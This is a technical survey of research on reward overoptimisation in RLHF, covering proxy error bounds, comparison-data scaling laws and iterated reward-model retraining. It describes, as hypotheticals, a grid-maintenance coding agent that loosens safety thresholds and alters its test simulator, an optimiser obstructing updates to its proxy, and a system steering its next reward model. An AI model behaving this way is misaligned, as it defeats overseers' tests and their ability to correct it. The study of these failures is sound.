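In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct an environment in which a slight error has severe consequences. Their motivating example is Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that mistakes the second case for the first will serve her more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

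The environment has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability p at each step and moves to an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward M and leads back to the common state. The best policy repeats this loop, and the worst one stays in the intermediate state forever, for an average reward of −1.

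Suppose M = 20 and the proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state +1. Staying there has an average proxy reward of 1. With p = 0.1, going round the loop has an average proxy reward of 1.75, so the agent goes round it, as the designer wants, and earns an average true reward of 1.58. With p = 0.01, the loop's average proxy reward falls to 0.21, so the agent stays in the intermediate state and earns an average true reward of −1. The proxy is the same in both cases, and the agent's behaviour changes at p = 1/19.

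This is consistent with the 2ε bound. The proxy is off by 2 in the intermediate state, so the bound allows a loss of up to 4, and at p = 0.01 the loss is about 1.2. An error of 2 is small relative to a reward of 20 but large relative to 0.19, the most any policy can average in that environment. The error needs to be small relative to the differences between policies, which can be far smaller than the largest reward.

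In the general result, the proxy is a mixture with weight 1 − β on the true reward and weight β on the *value* of each state, which includes the later rewards expected under a good policy. For any fixed minimum β above zero, maximising the proxy gives the worst possible average, −1, when M is large enough and p is small enough. If M and p are fixed first, a small enough β is harmless. The limit is about 6% when M = 20 and p = 0.01, but only about 0.2% when M = 1,000 and p = 0.001.

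Marklund and colleagues show how standard reward learning can lead to this kind of proxy. People often judge a situation by where it is likely to lead, but the usual method assumes that they judge only the rewards already received. If people compare single steps in this way, the method learns each state's value instead of its reward, even with unlimited data, which corresponds to β = 1. In the three-state environment, maximising this proxy gives −1 whenever M is slightly above 1 and p is small. The method learns value instead of reward in other environments too, but the paper proves severe misalignment only for the three-state one. Learned rewards are also unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. Still, Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to be more widespread wherever an agent can't often revisit highly rewarding states but can easily linger in unrewarding states that lead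 to them.

### How much information a safe proxy must carry

The theorem on catastrophe in the first section measures fidelity in bits of information about the true reward. Marklund and colleagues show where the bound comes from with a special case in the same 2026 paper. They divide all outcomes at random into L groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so a proxy that is always safe has to rank a good outcome first in every group. If a fraction f of outcomes is good, this takes about log₂(1/f) bits per group, or about L · log₂(1/f) in total. With f = 1% and a million groups, that is about 6.6 million bits.

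Optimising a proxy with a small enough worst-case error would produce a nearly optimal outcome in every group, so the proxy must carry at least this much information. A proxy may need much less information to be accurate about the outcomes of ordinary behaviour, but that accuracy doesn't protect against an agent that can bring about other outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who notices this can usually fix that loophole, but there are too many loopholes to find and exclude in advance.

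The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns anything about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect an agent to do better if the designer keeps updating the proxy, for example by giving feedback on the agent's actions or answering its questions about uncertain outcomes. They leave open when this would be enough to prevent catastrophe.

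## How fast the proxy must improve to keep pace

Whether a designer can avoid overoptimisation by updating the proxy depends partly on how fast the proxy improves. As the optimiser gets stronger, the proxy's remaining errors must shrink fast enough that they don't outweigh the gains from optimising it. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to fixed reward models give a first estimate of the required rate.

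### Two limits of the fitted curve

For best-of-n, gold reward at a distance d = √KL from the base policy follows

R(d) = d(α − βd).

A better proxy has a smaller β. If α stays constant while β goes to zero, the two orders of limits give opposite infinities:

lim(β→0) lim(d→∞) R(d) = −∞

lim(d→∞) lim(β→0) R(d) = +∞

For a joint limit, let the distance grow in inverse proportion to β, so that d = c/β for some constant c. Then

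R = (c/β)(α − c).

The factor c/β grows without bound as β shrinks, so the outcome depends on whether c is below or above α. With α = 1, the formula gives:

| c | Gold reward at β = 0.1 | Gold reward at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the peak) | 2.5 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | −1.1 | −11 |
| 2 | −20 | −200 |

Two designers could both make β ten times smaller and let the optimiser go ten times as far, yet end with gold rewards of 9 and −11. Gold reward always goes to plus infinity if d grows more slowly than 1/β, and to minus infinity if d grows faster.

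With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula for reinforcement learning gives a break-even distance of about 22,000 instead of 10. So how fast the proxy must improve depends heavily on which formula holds far beyond the measured range.

It is also an assumption that β can go to zero, since the roughly logarithmic trend in Gao and colleagues' measurements covers only proxies of up to 3 billion parameters. If β levels off at some positive value beyond that size, enlarging the proxy can't keep pace with unlimited optimisation. The right-hand column of the table is also far outside the range of any experiment. At β = 0.01, the peak is at 2,500 nats, which best-of-n would need about 10¹⁰⁸⁶ candidates to reach.

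### Squared error and the number of candidates

Huang and colleagues derive a rate from the proxy's error instead of a fitted curve. As before, δ is the proxy's root-mean-square error and C is the coverage number of a good comparison policy. If the highest possible reward is 1 and n is large enough compared with C, best-of-n falls short of the comparison policy by at most about

C · log(1/δ)/n + √n · δ,

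up to constant factors. The first term is the cost of drawing too few candidates, and the second is the cost of the proxy's errors. Huang and colleagues also prove that the second term is real. For any n above some minimum, and any δ up to ¼, there is a proxy for which best-of-n loses about that much, up to logarithmic factors.

If n is to grow without limit, the mean squared error δ² must fall faster than 1/n. For the rare flaw from the first section, the mean squared error is proportional to q, so q must also fall faster than 1/n. The n that balances the two terms grows more slowly than this condition allows, roughly like (C/δ)^(2/3), so reducing δ to a tenth increases that number of candidates only about fivefold.

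Making the proxy more accurate takes more data. In ordinary estimation with a fixed number of parameters, squared error falls in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of observations. At that rate, M would have to grow faster than n for the proxy to keep pace. The error of a reward model need not fall at this rate.

### A law for the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues start from the comparisons between answers. Their model has a large collection of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs of answers, which the designer chooses without knowing anything about the rewards or the prompt.

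The base policy picks a relevant answer without regard to its reward, so it averages μ. The optimised policy may use the comparisons in any way at all, provided that its KL divergence from the base policy averages at most K. Its average gain over the base policy is then at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof treats the two quantities inside the minimum separately. The reward of the base policy's answer is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and any method of raising a normal variable's mean by g requires a KL divergence of at least g²/(2σ²) nats. K nats can therefore raise the mean reward by at most σ√(2K).

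The other half of the proof is a count of the answers that the annotators saw. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and any other answer has an expected reward of μ, whatever the comparisons show. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best relevant answer that the annotators saw. On average, they saw at most 2pM relevant answers. The expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, and the extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average answer instead.

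This argument doesn't depend on a reward model, so the limit holds however the designer trains one. With σ = 1, p = 1 and 100,000 comparisons, the gain can't exceed 4.9 standard deviations at any KL. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 5.4.

### Past the recommended budget

To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses at most M comparisons. If the labels contain no errors, this gives a complete ranking. The base policy chooses uniformly among the relevant answers in this set. The optimised policy draws e^K of them at random, or takes them all if there are fewer, and returns the highest-ranked one. Its KL divergence from the base policy is at most K nats.

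For large K and M, the gain is at least about σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}). The square root halves M's contribution to the logarithm, so for large budgets this lower bound is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of at most about √2.

A similar result holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of preference data. In this model, the better of two answers wins a comparison with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference in their rewards on a suitable scale. The designer then ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win.

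Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the budget K in step with log(pM). They write that a slower increase wastes some of the possible improvement, but that with anything faster "we risk over-optimizing against the proxy". Their theorems don't establish the risk of over-optimizing. The lower bound holds for every K, including values far above the recommended one.

The reason is that the constructed proxy gives each answer its expected true reward given all the comparisons. Any policy's average score therefore equals its average true reward, so raising one raises the other. A larger K only gives the optimiser more policies to choose from. The gain levels off when the data run out but never falls.

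This kind of proxy also removes the winner's curse from the auction example. A bidder who lowers a high estimate by the right amount before bidding does not overpay on average. But the right amount depends on the true distribution of values, which Aouad and colleagues build into their proxy. A neural network that learns from comparisons is not guaranteed to make the right adjustment, and the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

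With the constructed proxy, the gain goes to plus infinity in either order of the limits. If K goes to infinity first, the gain reaches a plateau that rises without bound as M grows. If M goes to infinity first, the gain grows in proportion to √K. With the fitted curve, the two orders give opposite infinities.

Aouad and colleagues describe their model as close to that of Marklund and colleagues, in which a fixed proxy with too little information leads to catastrophe. The models differ in their baselines. When the proxy has no information about an answer, Aouad and colleagues assume the answer is on average as good as the base policy's, whereas Marklund and colleagues assume it is much worse than an ignorant policy's result. The proxy in the Marklund model scores only outcomes, so it can't favour the ignorant policy's outcomes because of how they came about. The proof covers proxies that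 equal the expected true reward, so even a proxy with that property doesn't prevent the catastrophe. When the proxy's information falls behind in this model, the agent does worse than what the designer already had.

### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested their law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model judged 300 pairs per prompt, giving 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidates each, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. They also reweighted the candidates by an exponential function of the proxy score, which approximates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

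With noiseless labels, the formula a + b√(log M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. Growth in proportion to √M fitted much worse, at 72% to 80% in the cases with the smallest and largest proxies. With noise that changed about a third of the labels, the first formula still accounted for 95% to 96%.

A plain logarithm, log M, did nearly as well as its square root, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. If we scale the two curves to agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. But the choice matters a great deal for extrapolation. If the gain grew in proportion to log M, the number of comparisons needed to match a gain of σ√(2K) would be exponential in √K instead of K. The theorem rules this out in the long run for independent normal rewards, but the gold scores were not exactly normal. They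 were skewed towards low values on all four prompts the researchers examined.

The fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so they don't test the recommended budget. The largest n corresponds to about 8 nats, while log 300,000 is 12.6. Unless p is small, optimisation against the proxies with the most data never exceeded the budget that Aouad and colleagues recommend.

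The number of prompts and the number of training steps also grew with the amount of data. The smallest data set had 600 comparisons covering two prompts, and the largest had 300,000 covering 1,000. Training made a single pass in batches of 600, so the proxy with the least data took one training step and the one with the most took 500. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer training. Gao and colleagues found that repeating the same comparisons barely helps, which suggests that data matters more, but Aouad and colleagues report no run that separates the two effects.

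A deeper problem is that all the test prompts were new. In the model, comparisons give information only about the answers compared, so proxies tested on entirely new answers should not have improved. Any improvement came from generalisation. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a loose measure of how well comparisons generalise to other prompts, but the model doesn't explain how this happens. The close fit is therefore good evidence for a regularity over this range of data, but weak evidence for the proposed mechanism.

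If the regularity holds more widely, we can use it to estimate how fast β falls as the number of comparisons, M, grows. The peak of the best-of-n curve has height α²/(4β). If α stays constant and the peak grows like √(log M), then β falls like 1/√(log M), so reducing β tenfold requires log M to grow a hundredfold. For example, a designer with β = 0.1 at 100,000 comparisons would need 10⁵⁰⁰ comparisons to reach β = 0.01.

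### The cost in comparisons

To get the full gain σ√(2K) from a budget of K nats, the designer needs log(1 + 2pM) to be at least K. That takes at least about e^K/(2p) comparisons, whatever the method. Comparing all pairs takes about e^(2K)/(2p²), because the set then contains about e^K relevant answers. So the number of comparisons needed to keep pace grows exponentially with K, at a rate between e^K and e^(2K).

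For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so these limits correspond to n and n², apart from constant factors. With p = 1, the numbers are:

| KL budget K | Candidates n | Fewest comparisons for the full gain | Comparisons if annotators judge all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 150 | 27 | 1,500 |
| 6 | 1,100 | 200 | 81,000 |
| 8 | 8,100 | 1,500 | 4.4 million |
| 10 | 60,000 | 11,000 | 240 million |
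| 20 | 1.3 billion | 240 million | 10¹⁷ |

Each additional nat multiplies the number of comparisons by between 2.7 and 7.4. If only one answer in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, the figures in the third column grow by a factor of 100 and those in the last column by a factor of 10,000.

These figures assume that the optimiser turns KL into reward as efficiently as possible. Reinforcement learning does not, so putting its KL into the formula would overstate the data it needs.

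A similar exponential relationship appears in Marklund and colleagues' special case, where the number of bits a safe proxy needs is proportional to L, the number of groups of outcomes. An agent needs only log₂ L bits to know which group is attainable, so each extra bit it learns about its environment doubles the information the proxy must contain.

### Choosing comparisons in light of earlier results

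Aouad and colleagues assume that the designer picks all the pairs without knowing any rewards. This rules out a tournament, in which winners go on to meet other winners. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, 2017) proves that a modified knockout tournament can find a nearly best item among m. For a given accuracy and confidence, the number of noisy comparisons it needs is proportional to m, while comparing all pairs takes about m²/2.

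At K = 10, the relevant set has about 22,000 answers. Without noise, a knockout tournament finds the best of them in about 22,000 comparisons instead of 240 million. That is enough if the designer already knows the prompt, but to prepare for any prompt, the designer needs the whole ranking, which takes about 320,000 comparisons with an efficient sorting method.

Choosing pairs adaptively thus reduces the number of comparisons needed from roughly n² to roughly n, but it can't remove the exponential growth in K while rewards are independent. An answer that nobody has compared yet is a random draw, however the designer picks it, and M comparisons involve at most 2M answers.

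Choosing comparisons adaptively matters even more when rewards are far apart and labels are noisy. Suppose that, under the Bradley–Terry model, two good answers have rewards 5 and 6 units above a weak one. They beat the weak answer 99.3% and 99.8% of the time. Telling the good answers apart at two standard errors therefore takes about 4,000 comparisons against the weak answer, but only about 15 against each other.

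Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, identify this as why earlier guarantees for training with fresh comparisons required an amount of data exponential in the range of rewards. Their algorithm periodically replaces the opponent with its own latest policy, so that good answers are compared with other good answers. They prove that the amount of data required then grows only polynomially with the range. Unlike Aouad and colleagues, they let the learner fit a reward function from a given class, so comparisons can also provide information about answers that were not compared.

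The same assumption excludes repeated rounds of preference training, because each round's pairs come from a policy trained using earlier comparisons. Aouad and colleagues list adaptive collection of comparisons as a direction for future work.

### When comparisons generalise

The other main assumption is that rewards are independent, so the rewards of earlier answers can't be used to predict the reward of a new one. This makes the resources needed grow exponentially. An invented example shows how much changes without this assumption.

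Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of 1,000 features that the reward model can compute from any answer, and the features are independent and normally distributed over the base policy's outputs. A proxy with slightly wrong weights has some correlation r with the true reward, and best-of-n achieves a fraction r of the gain from a perfect proxy at every n. True utility therefore grows without bound as n increases, as it did with normal error, even if the proxy is trained on a fixed set of comparisons.

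To stay within a fixed distance of the perfect proxy's gain, the designer must shrink 1 − r in proportion to 1/√K. In ordinary estimation of a fixed number of weights, 1 − r falls in proportion to 1/M, so M needs to grow only in proportion to √K. Raising K from 4 to 16 nats therefore doubles the number of comparisons needed, while e^K grows by a factor of about 160,000.

But independence also rules out harmful generalisation. In Aouad and colleagues' construction, an answer that nobody has compared gets an average score, so optimisation does not favour it. A real reward model may give a very high score to a kind of answer that was absent from its training data.

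In the earlier example of a proxy that learns to reward length, more comparisons between the base policy's answers would measure the benefit of length more precisely over the usual range, but would hardly reduce the error for very long answers. The proxy can't keep pace with an optimiser that makes answers ever longer, however fast M grows, unless some of the comparisons include those long answers.

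## Updating the proxy often enough: how far the optimiser may move in between

A proxy that overrates long answers can improve if people compare some of the long answers the optimiser has begun to produce. Developers can collect these comparisons by training in rounds. In each round, they optimise for a while, ask people to compare the new policy's outputs, train a new reward model on those choices, and then optimise further against it. The proxy is fixed only within a round, so the outcome depends on how far the policy moves before the next update.

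### Many short rounds

Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of k rounds. They assume that every round follows the same curve, with the same α and β, and that the distances d = √KL covered in each round add up. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each round gains

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)),

and the k gains add up to

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

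This exceeds the gain from a single round by βd log k. With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.4, the formula gives:

| Total distance d | Rounds k | Distance per round | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | −4.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 5 | 20 | −19.8 |
| 100 | 25 | 4 | 44.5 |

Splitting a total distance of 20 into five rounds turns a loss into a gain, but five rounds are not enough for a distance of 100. Whether the result is a gain or a loss depends only on the distance moved per round. A round produces a gain if that distance is less than exp(α/β), about 12.2 here, and a loss if it is greater.

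With any fixed number of rounds, gold reward therefore goes to minus infinity as d grows. It goes to plus infinity if the distance per round is fixed below 12.2, so the number of rounds has to grow at least in proportion to d. If it grows only like √d, each round also gets longer like √d and eventually becomes too long.

These limits describe the formula better than they describe any real model. A distance of 100 is 10,000 nats. A language model with finitely many possible answers can't gain reward forever, so α would have to fall at some point. Gao and colleagues ran no experiments with repeated rounds, and list checking their assumptions as future work.

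The coefficients may change earlier than that. A falling β would explain why overoptimisation shrank over the first few rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. More rounds also need more comparisons. A designer with 100,000 comparisons could run 50 rounds of 2,000 each. Gao and colleagues' reward models learned very little from fewer than about 2,000. Reusing earlier comparisons would help, though they come from policies that the optimiser has since moved away from.

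The assumption that distances add up comes from single runs, in which d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If each new reward model moves the policy in a different direction, the total distance from the base policy is shorter than the sum of the distances moved in each round. The limit on the length of a round stays the same, because it is based on the gain within that round.

### What frequent updates leave behind

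Increasing k offsets only the β term. Gao and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds do not change regressional effects, which they associate with α. The share of optimisation lost to random error is the same in a short round as in a long one, so switching to an equally noisy new reward model does not reduce it.

This conclusion depends on the distances adding up. In the earlier example of a KL penalty with normal error, raising true utility by 2 moved the policy 10 nats from the base, compared with 2 nats for a perfect proxy. If five rounds each raise true utility by 0.4 instead, and each new reward model's errors are independent of the earlier ones, the policy ends up only 3.6 nats from the base. With twenty rounds of 0.1 each, it ends up 2.4 nats away.

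The five reward models all push the policy towards higher true utility, but their errors push it in unrelated directions. Independent errors therefore partly average out over rounds, but errors that successive reward models share do not.

The formula also fails for very short rounds, because the curve's slope is infinite at d = 0. At d = 20, it gives a gold reward of 51 for a thousand rounds and 107 for a million, and the figure keeps growing with k. Mroueh's bound allows a gain of at most √2 per unit of distance (for a standard deviation of 1), and with these coefficients the formula exceeds that bound once a round is shorter than about 0.36, or 0.13 nats. Gao and colleagues expect such a minimum distance but leave its value to further research.

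They also tried the curve d(α − βd^γ), whose slope at zero is α. With this curve, more frequent updates raise the total gain towards a limit of αd. The best fits had small γ, which makes the curve nearly the same as the logarithmic one except at very short distances. Data from longer runs therefore can't show how much a developer would gain by updating almost continuously.

### Changing which attributes the proxy counts

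Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a version of their resource model in which the designer looks at the state at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the optimiser off.

Regular updates alone do not guarantee a good outcome. Against a worst-case optimiser, the designer's best choice is to switch it off immediately (Proposition 3). Such an optimiser can raise an attribute the proxy counts by a tiny amount while lowering one it omits by an enormous amount. If the optimiser's speed has no limit, it can do this between any two updates, however close together they are.

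They therefore assume that the optimiser is *efficient*, meaning that it changes attributes no more than its gain in proxy score requires. More exactly, no other feasible state scores at least as high on the proxy while changing at least one attribute by less and none by more. An efficient optimiser may still reduce omitted attributes, but it uses all the resources this frees to increase counted ones.

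By Theorem 3, the proxy should include the J most sensitive attributes, meaning those that yield the most true utility per unit of resource, and should equal true utility with the omitted attributes held at their current values. If these J attributes are all strictly more sensitive than the rest, every efficient change that raises the proxy also raises true utility, provided the state stays within some neighbourhood of the current one.

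A unit of resource is worth more in a counted attribute than in an omitted one, so moving it from the omitted attribute to the counted one raises true utility. The sensitivities change as the state moves, but for a short move of length x, the gain is proportional to x and the correction for this change is proportional to x², so the gain outweighs the correction when x is small enough. The proof assumes that true utility is concave, that the constraint function is convex and that both are twice continuously differentiable.

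Proposition 4 turns this into a speed condition. Between two updates, the state moves at most

speed × interval.

If every state within that distance lies inside the neighbourhood from Theorem 3, true utility is certain to rise until the next update, when the designer can choose a new proxy.

The earlier worked example, with four attributes and an exponential constraint, shows what happens if the interval is too long. At the start, the first two attributes are the most sensitive, so the right proxy is s₁ + s₂. Optimising it raises true utility until all four attributes reach 0, where true utility peaks at 0. Suppose the designer checks just before the peak, correctly keeps the proxy and checks again later. If each omitted attribute has fallen by 0.1 since the peak, true utility at the second check is −0.02, and if each has fallen by 0.5, it is −0.34. If each has fallen by 2, everything gained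 since the start is lost. For small falls, the loss is about twice the square of the fall, so checking twice as often cuts the loss to a quarter. An optimiser that moves ten times as fast needs checks ten times as often to keep the loss the same.

Proposition 4's guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, which can happen before the designer reaches the best state. In the same example, suppose the state is (−1, −1, −1, 1.06), with a true utility of −1.94. The first three attributes have a sensitivity of 2.7 and the fourth has 0.35, so the best trade is to take resources from the fourth. But if the proxy counts two of the first three, an efficient optimiser may take resources from the remaining one instead, and true utility falls slightly.

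Proposition 5 removes this obstacle by also requiring the optimiser to hold constant every attribute the proxy omits. The proxy now counts only the most and the least sensitive attributes. In the example, the first round brings the first and fourth attributes to 0.49 each, which raises true utility to −1.02. The second round pairs an attribute at −1 with one at 0.49 and brings both to 0, which raises true utility to −0.51. The third round does the same with the remaining pair, and true utility reaches its maximum of 0.

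With this protection, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility, so the optimiser may work as hard and as fast as it can between updates. The frequency of updates affects only the speed of progress. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process converges to the best state, although their argument needs a small correction. If the least sensitive attribute is already at its floor, it cannot be lowered further, and the process can get stuck. The designer should then choose the least sensitive attribute that is still above its floor.

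### What the guarantees require

The designer has to know how the sensitivities compare. Suppose that in the worked example the designer undervalues the omitted attributes by a factor m and therefore switches off too late. Even continuous checks can't correct this, because the designer repeats the misjudgement at every update. True utility ends at the same value as it did under unlimited optimisation of a complete proxy with weights wrong by the same factor, for example −2.2 for m = 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality to future work.

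The designer also has to see the whole state, including the attributes that the proxy omits. In the recommendation example, the proxy omits community well-being because it is hard to measure. An occasional survey might be good enough for choosing the next proxy even if it is too slow and expensive for constant optimisation, but any delay in getting the results adds to the interval. If the designer checks every week and the results are three weeks old, the system may have moved for up to four weeks since the data were collected.

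The faster the optimiser moves, the harder it is to update the proxy in time. A speed limit that holds for one system may not hold for its successor, so the designer has to shorten the interval between updates or slow the system down. As in Gao and colleagues' formula, the number of updates has to grow with the total distance the optimiser moves.

A speed limit caps the damage even from an optimiser that wastes resources, because the designer can switch the optimiser off after one bad interval. In the worked example, an optimiser that lowers both omitted attributes by 0.1 for almost no gain leaves the designer about 0.2 worse off, while an efficient optimiser that passes the peak by the same amount leaves them only 0.02 worse off. Gains are certain only if the optimiser is efficient or the omitted attributes are protected.

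An efficient optimiser may still obstruct updates to the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the designer must make sure the system does not interfere with these updates, but they assume this in their model. If keeping the system open to correction uses resources, openness is another attribute that the proxy may omit. An efficient optimiser could then sacrifice it to raise the proxy score, as it could any other omitted attribute.

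### Updating when the proxy's accuracy runs out

A designer can update the proxy whenever it is no longer accurate enough for the next step, rather than at fixed intervals. An appendix to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explores this idea. The designer knows an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Optimisation continues as long as the paper's stopping rule guarantees that true reward will rise. When the guarantee ends, an *oracle*, such as an expensive expert evaluation, supplies a better proxy and a smaller limit on the angle.

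According to Proposition 6, the procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward if the limit on the angle goes to zero. The designer doesn't need to limit the speed of optimisation separately, because optimisation pauses until the oracle responds.

The printed algorithm can end too early, however, because it stops as soon as the current proxy offers no further gain. Suppose an assistant answers each request with A or B, and common requests are three times as frequent as rare ones. The proxy gives A an advantage of 2 on common requests and 1 on rare ones, while the true advantages are 2 and −1. The angle between the two rewards is 53 degrees. If the oracle gives a limit of 55 degrees, every step passes the test, and the assistant ends up always answering A, although B is better for rare requests. Calling the oracle again at the end would fix this.

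### When updates change the next round's data

Updating a reward model changes the policy, which changes the outputs that people compare in the next round. *Performative prediction* is the study of models whose use affects the data they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the customer more interest, which makes default more likely.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses repeated retraining on the data that the previous model produced. If changing the model's parameters by one unit shifts the data by at most ε, and shifting the data by one unit moves the best parameters by at most κ, then a round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εκ.

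If εκ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model, which further retraining leaves unchanged. At εκ = 0.5, ten rounds bring the model about a thousand times closer to the stable one. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that each update has to improve the model by more than the resulting shift in the data sets it back. In preference training, a stronger KL penalty lowers ε by making the policy respond less to changes in the reward model. But the theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, and neural network losses generally aren't strongly convex.

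If εκ is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least ½ and 1 if it predicts less. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Preference training could behave similarly. A penalty on long answers might make the next policy's answers much too short, and the new comparisons might then lead to an equally excessive reward for length.

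Retraining on all the data so far avoids the oscillation in this example. The predictions are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and so on, converging to ½. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves a much more general result for *no-regret* methods, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. A random mixture of the models such a method produces becomes stable, however strongly the data respond. Finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable when εκ exceeds 1, but using a mixture avoids this difficulty.

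A reward model can be stable while the policy's outputs are still poor. A stable reward model fits comparisons between the outputs that its own policy produces. If the policy never produces a better kind of answer, the comparisons never include one, and retraining changes nothing. A stable model may also not be the best predictor once its effect on the data is counted. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the gap between the stable and the best parameters is at most proportional to ε. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) shows that retraining can find the best solution when a model shifts only the mean of the data, but that a gap remains when it also changes the covariance. For language models, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites evidence that repeated training on generated text can make that text less varied.

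These models also assume that the data respond only to the current model. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) considers people who learn to anticipate updates. If a company changes its spam filter only every few months, spammers do best to adapt to the current filter. If it retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, they do best to write emails for the next filter. Some ride-sharing drivers do something similar when they log off together to trigger higher fares.

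Faster updates can still benefit both sides. Zrnic and colleagues prove this for logistic regression when people can change their features but not their true labels. With other loss functions, either side may do worse. Ordinary preference training optimises only against the current reward model. A system that could predict updates might choose its outputs to influence the next reward model, and updating more often would not prevent that.

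## Experiments in which the reward model is retrained

Researchers have collected new comparisons during training since early work such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots, and kept collecting comparisons of short clips as the agents improved. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward models captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on endlessly.

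Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had to collect fresh comparisons during training to get their best results in summarisation. But continuous collection complicated the software and made labels harder to check, so they recommended collecting comparisons in large batches. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated the reward model and the policy about once a week. Their reward models had been unreliable for high-scoring answers, where comparisons were scarce, and each improved policy produced more such answers to compare. In a test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred the policy whose training included these newer comparisons.

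Retraining the reward model also makes its old scores out of date. According to the survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), the 2021 method PEBBLE therefore rescores an agent's stored behaviour whenever the reward model changes.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi describe *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* as the first systematic study of overoptimisation over several rounds. Their base policy is a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions. The proxies have 70 or 160 million parameters, and the gold reward model has 7 billion. Each round goes as follows:

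1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picks the better one.
2. A new reward model trains on the comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint every time.
3. PPO optimises a policy against the reward model for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty.

The resulting policy writes the answers for the next round. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for every variant except one, which had four. They measured gold scores on 2,000 unseen instructions and varied three parts of the procedure:

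| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for training the reward model | The newest 1,000, a sample of constant size from all rounds, or all comparisons pooled | Pooling gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward that the policy maximises | The newest model's score, the mean or minimum over all models so far, or the score of a model with averaged weights | Little difference with the 70M models; the mean and minimum gained most from the 160M models and approached the results of pooling |
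| Starting point of the policy | The base policy, the last round's policy, or a mix of the last round's starting and final weights | The base policy was the most robust choice and the last round's policy the worst |

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once KL exceeded about 200 nats. When training restarted from the base policy each round, the fourth-round gold score stayed positive even at high KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most variants improved little after the third round, and all still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

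Pooling changes both the number of comparisons and their source. By the fourth round, the pooled data contain 4,000 comparisons, up from 1,000 in the first. The first proxy may have been unusually weak, since Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance. But the variant that used only the newest 1,000 comparisons also improved greatly on the first round. Its data set was no larger, so the source of the comparisons must matter too. A run with 4,000 comparisons from the base policy would show how much of pooling's advantage comes from quantity alone, but Wolf and colleagues report no such run.

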